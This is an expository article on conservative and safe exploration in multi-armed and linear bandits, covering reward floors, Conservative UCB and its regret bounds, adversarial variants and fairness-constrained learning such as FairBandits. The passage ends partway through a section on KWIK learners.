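# Conservative exploration: how a safety or fairness floor limits what a learner can try, how fast it learns and what it loses

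## Learning by trial when every trial must be acceptable

Conservative exploration is the branch of learning theory that studies how a learner can try options of unknown value while guaranteeing that its results stay above a standard set beforehand. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduce the problem through an invented company, Zonlex, which earns a little money from every click on its landing page. Its engineers have refined that page for years. The manager suspects that some alternative would earn a good deal more, but the company needs cash to operate and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. An ordinary learning algorithm experiments freely in its early rounds and may well lose more than that, but the company cannot find a better page without experimenting. The usual industry practice is an A/B test on, say, a tenth of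 the visitors. This caps the loss, but somebody must decide when to stop the test, and if the two best pages earn nearly the same, telling them apart can take a very long time.

### Bandits, regret and optimism

The mathematical model behind the Zonlex story is the multi-armed bandit, which Herbert Robbins introduced in 1952. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines that look alike but pay differently. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K options, called arms or actions, and receives a reward. The reward from arm i is a fixed average μᵢ plus noise, a random error that averages zero. The learner doesn't see what reward the other arms would have given in that round, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls bandit feedback. For example, a news site that shows a reader one headline finds out only whether the reader clicked on that headline.

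Regret is the usual measure of performance. It is the reward lost, summed over all rounds, compared with always playing the best policy that respects the same floor, where "floor" means the lowest reward, safety level or fair share that the learner's choices may deliver. For Zonlex the comparison is simply with the best page, since a page at least as good as the current one can never break a floor set below the current one. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and aₜ the arm played in round t, then

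R(T) = T·μ* − (μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)).

A learner whose regret grows in proportion to T loses as much per round at the end as at the start, so any useful algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T.

The speed of learning depends on how quickly each arm's observed average approaches its true average. After n plays of an arm, the two are within roughly 1/√n of each other. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the precise radius for rewards between 0 and 1 as √(2·log(2T²K/δ)/n), which holds for all K arms and all T rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The logarithm changes little, but because of the √n, halving the error takes four times as many plays.

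The simplest way to use this fact is to try every arm N times and then always play the one that did best. With two arms, the trial phase loses about N and each later round may lose about 1/√N, so the total regret over T rounds is about N + T/√N. The best choice of N is about T^(2/3), which gives regret of the same order. The upper confidence bound rule, UCB, does better. In every round, it computes the highest average still compatible with the data for each arm, which is the top of the arm's confidence interval, and plays the arm for which this value is largest.

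The proof that UCB works is short, and later sections will need it. Suppose every interval contains its arm's true value. The best arm's true value is then no higher than the top of its own interval, which is no higher than the top of the chosen arm's interval. So the loss in this round is at most the width of the chosen arm's interval. An arm that the learner plays n times contributes widths of about 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, which sum to at most 2√n. With K arms sharing T rounds, the worst case is an even split of T/K plays each, which gives a total of about 2√(KT). Regret therefore grows like √T, up to a logarithmic factor. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. Foster and Rakhlin also show that no algorithm can achieve regret of lower order than √(KT) on every problem, although UCB's regret grows only logarithmically on a fixed problem where the arms differ clearly.

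UCB favours arms with wide intervals. Those are exactly the arms whose revenue nobody at Zonlex can vouch for.

### What a trial teaches in the linear model

A learner cannot try every option separately when there are thousands of possible pages or a continuous range of doses, so most of the theory assumes that options share structure. In the linear bandit, an action is a vector x of d numbers, and its average reward is the inner product ⟨x, θ⟩ = x₁θ₁ + … + x_dθ_d, where θ is a fixed parameter vector that the learner does not know. Each trial therefore gives the learner some information about every action whose vector points partly in the same direction.

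The learner estimates θ by least squares, which picks the parameter whose predictions have the smallest total squared error on the rewards so far, usually with a small penalty λ on large parameters. The quality of the estimate depends on the Gram matrix

V = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + xₜxₜᵀ,

a running record of the directions in which the learner has acted (here xₜ is the action of round t, and I is the identity matrix). Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the true θ lies, in all rounds at once, inside an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂. This ellipsoid is the confidence set: the parameter values still compatible with the data at the chosen probability. The uncertainty about the reward of an action x is then β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x), where β grows only like √(d·log t). If each action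 is a separate coordinate, V simply counts the plays of each arm and the formula gives back the 1/√n of the ordinary bandit. Their optimistic algorithm, which plays the action with the highest plausible reward, has regret of order d√T up to logarithms.

Suppose a web page has two features, the size of its headline and the number of its pictures, and the company has shown the page x = (1, 0) ten thousand times. With λ = 1, the Gram matrix has 10,001 and 1 on its diagonal. With θ₁ on the horizontal axis and θ₂ on the vertical axis, the plausible parameters fill a tall, very thin ellipse. Ignoring the factor β, the uncertainty is about 1/100 in θ₁ and about 1 in θ₂. Showing the same page another ten thousand times would make the ellipse thinner but no shorter.

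Suppose instead that the company varies the second feature slightly, showing (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) equally often over the ten thousand rounds. The second diagonal entry becomes 101, and the learner knows θ₂ to within about 1/10. With variations of 0.05, the entry is 26 and the error is about 1/5. The information grows with the square of the variation, so a company that allows half the variation needs about four times as many rounds to estimate θ₂ equally well.

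The smallest eigenvalue of V measures how much the learner knows about the direction it knows least about (here, straight up the page). Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) derive the general version of the square law in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*. In its simplest form, random trials of length ε in d dimensions add about ε²/d to this eigenvalue per round. A floor that keeps ε small therefore makes the eigenvalue grow slowly, which is the main way safety slows learning.

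### Where the floor can sit

Zonlex has a floor on its running total. Write μ₀ for the average reward of the baseline, the existing action or policy that the learner knows to respect the floor, and α for the conservativeness level, the fraction of the baseline's reward that the learner may give up. A cumulative floor requires

μ(a₁) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α)·t·μ₀ for every round t.

For Zonlex α is 0.1, and a smaller α means a stricter floor. The left side minus the right side is the budget, the surplus the learner can use for trials. Each round of the baseline adds α·μ₀ to it, so at α = 0.1 nine rounds of the old page build enough budget for one round of a page that earns nothing. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, consider a looser variant in which a manager checks the total only every few days and the learner has until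 the next check to make up for a bad run.

In a clinical trial, a surplus from earlier patients' good results does not help the patient who gets a harmful dose today. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) therefore imposes a per-round floor, which requires the expected reward of every action to reach a threshold b with high probability, whatever the learner earned before. If b equals (1 − α) times the baseline's reward and the failure probabilities of all rounds add up to no more than δ, a learner that meets the per-round floor also meets the cumulative one. The converse is false, because a learner with a large budget can play a terrible arm for a while and still meet the cumulative floor. The protected quantity may also be something other than reward. Amani and colleagues have in mind an operator who sets prices in a power system to lower costs and must keep the grid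 within its operating limits in every round.

A third arrangement tolerates small breaches. In *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) add up the learner's breaches of the limit, counting rounds inside the limit as zero, and require only that this sum grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. The average breach per round then shrinks towards zero. Unlike with a cumulative floor, rounds inside the limit don't offset breaches. Ten rounds one unit over the limit and ten rounds one unit inside it cancel out in a running total, but they count as a breach of ten under this soft rule. The literature calls a per-round floor "hard" if it forbids breaches altogether.

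All of these floors apply to expected values, so noise can still produce a poor day on an acceptable page. In some models the expectation also averages over the learner's own random choices. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025) lets the learner choose a probability distribution over arms, and the best permitted choice may mix more than one arm. If one arm has reward 1 and cost 0.8, another has reward 0.2 and no cost, and the limit on expected cost is 0.4, the best policy chooses each arm half the time.

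### What the learner must know at the start

No algorithm can guarantee that it will meet an arbitrary hard floor if it starts with no knowledge of the rewards. In the first round it has no data, so any parameter that the assumptions allow could be the true one, and under one of them its first choice may fall below the floor. Khezeli and Bitar avoid this problem by giving the learner a baseline arm with a known lower bound b₀ on its reward, and they require the floor b to be strictly less than b₀. The difference b₀ − b limits the mixing weight ρ, the size of the random change that the learner may add to a safe action. If b equalled b₀, the guarantee would leave no room for experiment.

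This assumption is mild where a company has run the same system for years, because historical data then give a good estimate of the baseline's performance, as Garcelon and colleagues point out. Wu and colleagues show that an algorithm can also learn the baseline's value as it runs, without much loss. Amani and colleagues assume only that θ has length at most S and that doing nothing (x = 0) is strictly within the limit, which together imply that all sufficiently small actions are safe too.

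The starting action needs slack, meaning that it must lie some way inside the limit. Genalti and colleagues assume a strictly permitted strategy whose cost the learner knows, which leaves room to explore in the early rounds. Gangrade and Saligrama note that regret guarantees under hard enforcement must worsen in proportion to one over the slack. Soft enforcement requires only that a permitted action exists, so the learner need not know a safe one in advance.

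### Hopeful about reward, fearful about safety

Nearly all the algorithms in this field read the same confidence set in two ways. Optimism judges an action's reward by the best plausible parameter, as UCB does. Pessimism judges its safety by the worst. When the floor is on reward itself, the two values in the linear model are

⟨x, θ̂⟩ + β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x) and ⟨x, θ̂⟩ − β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x),

so that the uncertainty which makes an action attractive to try is also what disqualifies it.

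Suppose the current page, which serves as the baseline, earns 0.50 per visit and the floor is 0.45. Page A has a confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.90, and page B has one from 0.46 to 0.60. Plain UCB plays A. Under a cumulative floor, the learner may also play A, provided its budget covers the worst plausible shortfall of 0.15. Wu and colleagues' Conservative UCB checks this every round and plays the baseline when the check fails. Under a per-round floor, the learner cannot play A, because A might earn less than 0.45. The learner can then play the baseline or, as Amani and colleagues do, choose optimistically among the actions that are safe under every plausible parameter, which here gives B.

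But if A has nothing in common with the other pages, playing B will never narrow A's interval, and a learner under a per-round floor can never try A. Linear structure solves this because safe actions that point partly in A's direction give information about A. Lotteries also solve it. Playing A with probability 1/4 and the current page otherwise has a worst plausible expectation of 0.45, which just meets the floor.

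Recent algorithms still use this pattern of optimism about reward and pessimism about safety. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), the learners choose optimistically within the set of actions that are safe for every plausible parameter. When that set is empty or they have too little data, they play the baseline with a small random change. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) applies the pessimistic half to reinforcement learning, where actions have consequences over many steps. Its algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come, and switches to a known safe policy once the sum reaches the limit. The algorithm in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) computes an optimistic target, draws a straight line to it from the known safe action, and plays the last point on the line that passes a conservative test.

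Where small breaches are tolerable, the learner can be optimistic about safety as well as reward, excluding only actions that break the limit under every plausible parameter. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) calls this approach "doubly optimistic". As long as the confidence set is valid, the best permitted action is never excluded, so the UCB argument applies almost unchanged. Gangrade and Saligrama list bounds of order d√T, up to logarithms, for both the regret and the total breach.

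The proof for UCB fails at its first step when the learner must be pessimistic about safety, because it compares the chosen arm with the best one and so needs the best one to be available. Under a hard floor, as Amani and colleagues stress, the best permitted action may lie outside the set that the learner can certify as safe, and the learner then cannot choose it, however high its plausible reward. The loss in a round now has two parts: the width of the confidence interval, as before, and the difference in reward between the best permitted action and the best one that the learner can certify. The second part shrinks only as the certified set grows towards the best permitted action, and how fast it grows depends on the trials the floor allows.

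## 2008 to 2016: Earning a surplus before taking risks

Under a cumulative floor, a learner's total reward after t rounds may fall at most αμ₀t below what it would have earned by always playing the baseline. This shortfall is called the regret to the baseline. Researchers asked how small it could be well before anyone formulated the Zonlex problem, and their first answer was encouraging.

### With full feedback, protection is nearly free

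That answer concerns full feedback, where the learner finds out after each round what every option would have earned, just as an investor who holds one share can still look up the prices of the others. In *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average*, Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008) study a learner who divides its weight among N options in this setting. They first show a defect in the standard algorithms, using two options over T rounds. The first option earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while the second earns 0, 1, 0, 1. Each earns T/2 in total, and so does a learner that keeps its weight evenly split. A standard algorithm raises the weight of the first option by about 1/√T after each of its gains, just before the second option's turn to gain. It therefore loses about 1/√T in every second round and ends about √T behind the even split, which requires no learning.

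Smaller steps reduce this loss but make the algorithm slower to follow an option that really is better. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that for algorithms whose weights depend only on the difference between the options' totals, the regret to the best option multiplied by the regret to the average is at least of order T.

Their own algorithm, Phased Aggression, avoids this limit by restarting. It can use any learning algorithm whose regret to the best option is at most R. In the first phase, the learning algorithm gets a share 1/R of the weight and the baseline gets the rest, so the mixture loses at most (1/R)·R = 1 to the baseline. The phase ends only when the best option has beaten the baseline by more than 2R. The learning algorithm trails the best option by at most R, so it is then more than R ahead of the baseline, and the mixture has gained at least 1. The second phase doubles the share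 to 2/R and risks a loss of 2, of which the earlier gain covers 1. The third risks a loss of 4, of which the earlier gains cover 3. The total loss to the baseline never exceeds about 1, however many phases there are.

The number of phases is about log R, so the regret to the best option rises from R to about R·log R. Even-Dar and colleagues show that some increase is unavoidable, because an algorithm with regret of order √T to the best option must, in the worst case, also have regret of order √T to the average, even with two options. But a logarithmic factor is a small increase for a guarantee that doesn't weaken as T grows. More recently, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, obtained similar protection without fixing the number of rounds in advance. Their regret to the baseline is of order log²T, and their algorithm also learns faster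 when the rewards come from a fixed distribution.

### What changes when the learner sees one reward

Zonlex has only bandit feedback, so it must play an arm to learn about it, and it loses reward if the arm is bad.

A rough calculation shows how a limit on losses restricts what the learner can detect. Suppose an arm is better or worse than the baseline by ε. The error after m plays is about 1/√m, so the learner needs about 1/ε² plays to tell which. If the arm is worse, those plays lose ε each, or about 1/ε in total. A learner that may lose at most B to the baseline and has K arms to investigate can lose about B/K on each, so it cannot reliably detect an advantage smaller than about K/B. It may therefore leave an arm that is better by that amount unused for all T rounds, forgoing about KT/B in reward.

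Lattimore (2015), in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, turns this trade-off into a theorem. Let Bᵢ be the worst regret to arm i that the learner is willing to accept. Up to constant factors, an algorithm can achieve a list of such values if and only if, for every arm i,

Bᵢ ≥ min{T, sum over the other arms j of T/Bⱼ}.

With two arms and a million rounds, the learner can keep its regret to each arm at about 1,000. It can lower its regret to the first arm to 100 if it accepts 10,000 to the second. If its regret to the first arm must stay constant, its regret to the second is on the order of one million, so it may never learn anything. Lattimore calls these results "elegant, but disappointing", because with full feedback, where the learner sees every arm's reward each round, constant regret to one arm raises the regret to the other by only a logarithmic factor.

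Unbalanced MOSS, a relative of UCB, attains the frontier. It computes an upper confidence bound for each arm and subtracts Bᵢ/T, so the more regret the learner accepts for an arm, the better that arm must look before the learner plays it. In Lattimore's simulations with ten arms, the version that favoured the first arm beat the version that treated all arms equally when the best arm was the first or second, and did worse when it was any of the other eight.

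A floor set as a fraction of revenue restricts the learner much less than one that permits a constant loss, because the permitted loss grows with time. Substituting B = αμ₀T into KT/B gives K/(αμ₀), which does not depend on T. With four alternatives and a baseline that earns 0.5, this is 80 at α = 0.1 and 800 at α = 0.01. The total loss caused by a fractional floor should therefore stay fixed however long the learner continues. But this calculation uses only the loss permitted at the end. By round 100, a floor with α = 0.1 permits a loss of 5, and nothing in Unbalanced MOSS keeps its early experiments within that amount.

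### Saving first and exploring later

Wu and colleagues aimed to meet the floor in every round. In a problem with μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each play of the baseline adds αμ₀ = 0.05 to the budget. An arm that earns 0.6 on average adds 0.15, one that earns 0.4 takes away 0.05, and one that earns nothing takes away 0.45.

The obvious way to stay above the floor is to build up a budget before exploring. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst. The learner plays the baseline until its budget covers the largest regret UCB could plausibly accumulate over the whole horizon, then runs UCB without further checks. If that regret is R, the saving phase lasts about R/(αμ₀) rounds. With K = 4 alternatives and T = 10,000 rounds, R is about √(KT) = 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. At α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, the learner saves for 4,000 rounds. At α = 0.01 it would need 40,000 rounds, which is longer than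 the horizon, so it would never try another arm.

In each round of saving, the learner forgoes the extra reward the best arm would have given, which may be a constant amount. The worst-case regret is therefore of order √(KT)/(αμ₀), so the floor multiplies the ordinary regret by 1/(αμ₀), here 20. A longer horizon does not help, because R grows with it and the learner must save more. BudgetFirst builds up a surplus at the start to cover losses that UCB would spread over the entire horizon.

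### Conservative UCB, step by step

Conservative UCB builds up only as much surplus as the next trial requires. The baseline is arm 0 and the alternatives are arms 1 to K. In each round t, the algorithm does the following.

1. For the baseline, set both ends of the confidence interval to μ₀, which the company knows from long use.
2. For every other arm i, with Nᵢ plays so far, compute the radius √(ψ(Nᵢ)/Nᵢ). The upper end θᵢ is the observed average plus the radius. The lower end λᵢ is the observed average minus the radius, or zero if that is negative, since no arm has a negative average. An untried arm has λᵢ = 0.
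3. Find the arm J with the highest upper end. This is the arm that plain UCB would play.
4. Add up the lower ends of all the arms played in rounds 1 to t − 1, counting an arm once for each play. Add λ_J for the proposed trial, and subtract the floor (1 − α)tμ₀. Call the result ξ.
5. If ξ is zero or more, play J. Otherwise play the baseline.

The function ψ makes the intervals wide enough to hold for all arms in all rounds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. A simple choice is ψ(s) = 2·log(Ks³/δ). As long as the intervals hold, ξ is never larger than the true budget would be after playing J, so a trial that passes the test cannot break the floor. Playing the baseline cannot break the floor either, because it adds to the budget.

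Consider the first trial. After t − 1 rounds of the baseline, an untried arm gives

ξ = (t − 1)μ₀ + 0 − (1 − α)tμ₀ = (αt − 1)μ₀,

which reaches zero at t = 1/α. The learner makes its first trial in round 10 if α = 0.1, and in round 100 if α = 0.01. The value of μ₀ makes no difference, because a richer baseline raises the savings and the floor in the same proportion.

One noisy observation hardly narrows an interval, so the lower end stays at zero and the next trial also counts as a total loss. As long as the lower end is zero, the learner can make one trial in every ten rounds, the same rate as Zonlex's A/B test on a tenth of its visitors. With four alternatives, δ = 1/10,000 and the simple ψ, an arm whose observed average is 0.6 needs about 140 plays before its lower end rises above zero.

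After that, Conservative UCB differs from the A/B test. Step 4 values past plays at the current lower ends, so when an arm's lower end rises from 0 to 0.1, each of its past plays counts for 0.1 more in the account. The budget therefore grows, trials become more frequent and evidence accumulates faster, without anyone having to decide when the test is over.

When the test fails, the learner could play, instead of the baseline, the arm whose confidence interval has the highest lower end, which may by then exceed μ₀. Wu and colleagues prefer this in practice, but argue that it improves the regret by no more than a constant factor.

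### Why the learner stops needing the baseline

With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB respects the floor in every round and has regret of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L = ψ(T) grows like log T. UCB without a floor already pays the first term. The floor adds the second term to it, where BudgetFirst multiplied the first.

The proof comes down to counting the rounds of the baseline. Look at the last round in which the learner fell back on it. The test failed in that round, so the deposits of αμ₀ from all earlier baseline rounds had not yet covered what the trials owed. The number of baseline rounds is therefore at most about the total debt divided by αμ₀, and what remains is to limit the debt of each arm. Valued at its lower end, an arm with N plays owes at most

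N·((1 − α)μ₀ − μᵢ) + √(L·N).

The first part is the arm's true shortfall against the floor, which is negative for an arm that earns more than the floor. The second part is a penalty for uncertainty.

If arm i's average is Δᵢ below the best arm's, UCB plays it at most about 4L/Δᵢ² times before its upper end falls below the best arm's, which keeps the debt below about 6L/Δᵢ. This argument fails for the best arm, which the learner may play for ever. But the best arm's average exceeds the floor by some amount g, so its debt after N plays is √(LN) − gN. This rises at first, peaks at L/(4g) and then falls, because the true surplus grows in proportion to N and the uncertainty only in proportion to √N. In the running example, an arm with average 0.6 has g = 0.15, so its debt peaks at about 1.7L after some 11L plays.

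Let Δ₀ be the distance between the baseline and the best arm. In both cases, each arm's debt is at most of order L/Δ₀, so K arms require about KL/(Δ₀αμ₀) rounds of the baseline. Each of these rounds adds Δ₀ to the regret, so Δ₀ cancels and the total added is about KL/(αμ₀). If the baseline is only slightly worse than the best arm, the learner may have to play it for many rounds, but each round adds little regret.

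This worst-case figure is often too pessimistic. The more exact form of the penalty that Wu and colleagues prove is essentially

(6L/(αμ₀)) × the sum over arms 1 to K of Δ₀/max{Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ}.

An arm that is 0.2 below the best contributes 0.5 to the sum if the baseline is 0.1 below the best, but only 0.05 if the baseline is 0.01 below. The learner discards clearly bad arms quickly, and the baseline rounds that offset their losses are almost as good as playing the best arm. The best arm always contributes 1, so the sum understates the benefit of a good baseline. The peak-debt argument is sharper here, since g = Δ₀ + αμ₀. With αμ₀ = 0.05, it puts the best arm's share of the penalty at about 3.3L when Δ₀ is 0.1, 0.8L when it is 0.01 and 0.1L when it is 0.001. If the baseline is already the best arm, playing it adds no regret.

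At the other extreme, α may be as small as 1/T. The budget for the entire horizon then covers only one trial of an unknown arm, which is too little for any algorithm to learn from.

If the company doesn't know μ₀, the learner estimates it like any other average and uses the upper end of the baseline's interval to compute the floor, and the constant 6 becomes 7. In *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, Du, Wang and Huang (2020) avoid the logarithm and obtain a penalty that does not grow with T for a related problem, in which the floor applies to the rewards actually received and the baseline's reward has no noise.

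### The part of the price that no algorithm avoids

Wu and colleagues also show that the factor 1/(αμ₀) is not a weakness of their method. Take any algorithm whose expected total reward after T rounds is at least (1 − α)μ₀T, whatever the averages of the other K arms. Then for some choice of those averages its expected regret is at least the larger of

K/((16e + 8)αμ₀) and √(KT)/√(16e + 8),

where 16e + 8 is about 51. The theorem assumes normally distributed noise with variance 1. It also requires both μ₀ and 1 − μ₀ to be at least √(K/T) times the larger of 1/(2√α) and √(e + 1/2), which rules out baselines very close to 0 or 1 and very short horizons. For K = 4, T = 10,000 and α = 0.1, this means that μ₀ must lie between about 0.04 and 0.96.

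The proof for a strict floor makes the earlier rough calculation exact. Suppose that every alternative is worse than the baseline by Δ = K/(4αμ₀T). To notice if one were instead better by Δ, an algorithm has to play each at least 1/(4Δ²) times, for a total loss of at least K/(4Δ). This equals αμ₀T, the entire loss the floor permits. An algorithm that respects the floor must therefore test some alternative too little, and it will miss that alternative if it is the best. It then forgoes an advantage of Δ for most of T rounds and loses ΔT = K/(4αμ₀), up to a constant.

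Which of the two terms is larger depends on the horizon T. With K = 4, μ₀ = 0.5 and T = 10,000, the floor's term is larger only when α is below about 0.006. For any fixed α, the ordinary √(KT) term eventually dominates as T grows, and the floor's share of the regret shrinks towards zero. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) later strengthened the lower bound in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, using a general method that also covers policies over many steps.

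The theorem uses the floor only at round T, the last round, so the worst-case loss is the same whether the floor is checked once at the end or in every round. Wu and colleagues warn, however, that in practice having to stay above the floor throughout usually makes results significantly worse, because the learner cannot explore early.

### Five simulated arms

They illustrate this with an invented problem in which the baseline earns 0.5 on average, one alternative earns 0.6 and three earn 0.4. One set of simulations ran for 10,000 rounds with values of α between 0 and 1, and another fixed α at 0.1 and varied the number of rounds. Each result is an average over about 4,000 runs.

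Conservative UCB's regret rose as α approached zero. At α = 0.1, its average regret per round eventually came close to that of UCB without a floor. The version that had to learn μ₀ did slightly worse than the version that knew it from the start. Part of this difference is unrelated to safety, because knowing μ₀ helped even at α = 1, where the floor is zero.

These simulations are useful because the proved bound is far too loose at this scale. With the simple ψ, L is about 76 and the formula gives a penalty of roughly 23,000, but a learner that played the baseline in all 10,000 rounds would lose only 1,000. The theory gives the correct dependence on α, K and T, but someone who wanted to know whether the loss from a floor is acceptable over a few thousand visitors would have to simulate it. The simulations cover only one problem, in which the baseline is second best among five arms, so they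 are weak evidence about the range of problems a company might face.

Unbalanced MOSS had very low regret in the same tests. Wu and colleagues set its regret target for each alternative at √(KT) + K/(αμ₀), which is 280 for α = 0.1, and its target for the baseline at KT divided by that number, about 143. The baseline's target is well below the loss of 500 that the floor permits by the final round. But the algorithm explored freely at the start and fell below the floor in the early rounds. This let it identify the better arm while Conservative UCB was still building its surplus. It also offers no high-probability guarantee on the floor, even at the end. It may be the better algorithm for a company that can borrow against next year's revenue, but Zonlex needs the cash now and can't use it.

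### When rewards follow no fixed average

All of this assumes that each arm has a stable average reward. Wu and colleagues also treat the adversarial case, where the alternatives' rewards can be any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, even one designed by someone who knows everything about the learner's method except its random draws. The baseline still gives a fixed reward of μ₀.

Confidence intervals don't help here, because past rewards need not resemble future ones. The learner instead uses an existing algorithm for adversarial bandits and keeps a running total of the rewards it has received. When that total is high enough to meet the floor even if the next round earns nothing, the learner follows the algorithm. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

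The existing algorithm's regret after t rounds is of order √(Kt), and the savings that the floor allows by then are αμ₀t. Once the savings exceed the regret, the learner never needs the baseline again. The two are equal at t = K/(αμ₀)², and since each round can add as much as 1 to the regret, the penalty is also of this order, times logarithms. In the running example, 1/(αμ₀) is 20 and its square is 400. At α = 0.01 the figures are 200 and 40,000. In the stable case, a baseline that was hard to beat also added little regret when played, and the two effects cancelled. That cancellation is lost here because the proof counts the maximum regret for every round before the savings overtake the regret.

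Wu and colleagues could not say whether the gap came from their algorithm, their analysis or the problem itself. A reviewer for ICML, the conference that published the paper, described it as a gap between 1/α and 1/α². Lattimore adapts Exp3, a standard adversarial algorithm that keeps a weight for each arm, by giving the favoured arm a larger starting weight. Its regret is at most B to that arm and of order KT/B to the others, up to a logarithmic factor. With B set as for Unbalanced MOSS, the algorithm meets the floor in expectation at the final round, for a penalty of order K/(αμ₀). So if the 1/α² is unavoidable, the reason must be the requirement that the floor hold in earlier rounds or with high probability.

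Later work on adversarial rewards has mostly pursued stricter protection, in which the learner may fall behind the baseline by only a constant in total, rather than by a fraction. Lattimore's theorem rules this out when the baseline is a single arm. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, avoid the obstacle by assuming a baseline that chooses at random and gives every arm a probability of at least p. The safe strategy in rock-paper-scissors, for example, plays each move a third of the time. The learner can then gather information about all arms while following the baseline. Their algorithm changes Phased Aggression only by dividing each observed cost by the probability of the action that produced it, which gives unbiased estimates for the actions it did not take. Its expected regret is at most 1 against the baseline and, up to logarithmic factors, of order √T/p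 against the best arm. They also prove that regret of order √(T/p) is unavoidable.

Zonlex could create such a baseline by showing a random alternative to a fraction α/2 of its visitors. This would use at most half of the loss its floor permits, but p would be only α/(2K). The bound of Müller and colleagues would then multiply √T by 2K/α, the same kind of penalty that made BudgetFirst so slow.

Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, extend the idea to choices that combine several arms, such as a route of several road segments. Their baseline must use every segment, but not every route. Expected regret to the baseline then grows like log T, and the learner doesn't have to know T. They also show that this assumption matters even when averages are stable. If the baseline is a single arm and the learner's regret to that arm stays logarithmic,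 then its regret to the better arm is of order T/log T in some two-arm problem.

None of these results settles the question from 2016, which concerns a single baseline arm and a loss that may grow with time. For adversarial rewards under a floor in every round, the best known penalty is still of order K/(αμ₀)² up to logarithms, while the lower bound is of order K/(αμ₀). The survey of conservative exploration in Hu and colleagues' October 2026 paper lists no result that closes this gap, and nobody else appears to have published one.

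## 2016 to 2025: Fairness rules that slow learning and fairness rules that feed it

Zonlex's floor protects the company's income. When the arms are people or groups, such as loan applicants, a floor can instead protect the arms by limiting how the learner divides its choices among them. Its effect on learning depends on which choices it forces. A rule against favouring a worse applicant over a better one can delay learning enormously, but a rule that guarantees every arm a share of the plays can supply the data the learner needs.

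### Never favour a worse applicant

In *Fairness in Learning* (2016), Joseph, Kearns and colleagues study a lender that chooses one of K applicants in each round. Arm i stands for a category of applicants, and its average reward μᵢ measures their quality. The lender may choose arm i with a higher probability than arm j only if μᵢ > μⱼ. With probability at least 1 − δ, this rule must hold for every pair of arms in every round.

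A lender that knew the averages could meet this rule by always choosing the best arm, which never favours a worse one. UCB breaks the rule while learning, because the arm it favours may turn out to be worse. Choosing uniformly at random always respects the rule, so the learner has a permitted action from the first round without knowing anything, unlike a learner under a hard floor on reward. The difficulty is gathering enough evidence to be allowed to stop choosing at random.

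Joseph and colleagues' algorithm, FairBandits, keeps a confidence interval for each arm. Two arms are linked if their intervals overlap, and chained if a series of links connects them. In each round, the algorithm finds the arm with the highest upper end and picks at random, with equal probability, among all the arms chained to it. It drops the other arms for good, because their averages must be lower than those of the chained arms if the intervals are valid.

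Suppose arm A has an interval from 0.60 to 0.80, B from 0.45 to 0.65 and C from 0.30 to 0.50. A and B might both average 0.62, so the learner must play them with equal probability. The same applies to B and C, which might both average 0.48. A and C must therefore also have equal probabilities, although the learner already knows that A is better than C. UCB would play A. If the true averages are the midpoints, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, the fair learner earns 0.55 per round on average, 0.15 less than always playing A. This continues until the radius of the intervals falls from 0.10 to below 0.075, which takes nearly 80% more plays of each arm.

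Zonlex's floor delays trials of unknown pages, whereas this rule makes the learner keep trying arms it already has good reason to abandon.

### Why the price grows with the number of arms

After t rounds of even play, each arm has about t/K plays and an interval about √(K/t) wide. The best arm may sit at one end of a chain with K links, so the worst arm in the chain can be K·√(K/t) below it. Summing this gap over T rounds gives a regret bound of order √(K³T), up to logarithms, which is K times UCB's bound of order √(KT). UCB's bound improves on the trivial bound of T after about K rounds, and FairBandits' does so after about K³. With 100 arms, ignoring constants, that is 100 rounds for UCB's bound and a million for FairBandits'.

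Joseph and colleagues show that no fair algorithm can avoid this slow start. In their example, the possible average rewards are spaced 1/(3K) apart between about 1/3 and 2/3. A coin toss gives each arm one of two neighbouring values, so any two adjacent arms have the same average with probability 1/4. The learner must treat them equally until it can rule out that they are equal. Detecting a difference of 1/(3K) takes about K² plays of each arm, or about K³ rounds, because the learner must divide its plays evenly among K arms. During those rounds it earns at most 1/2 + 1/K per round on average, while the best arm earns at least 2/3. The proof also holds for a weaker rule that requires equal treatment only of equally good arms. It covers only the first K³ rounds, so it does not show that the regret stays K times as large over much longer horizons.

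### Fair learners must know what they know

Real applicants come with information such as income or past defaults, and the lender must learn how this information predicts repayment. For this setting, Joseph and colleagues connect their rule to an older model called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner receives cases one at a time. For each case, it must either predict within ε of the truth or answer "I don't know" and then see the outcome. Its KWIK bound is the maximum number of times it will answer "I don't know".

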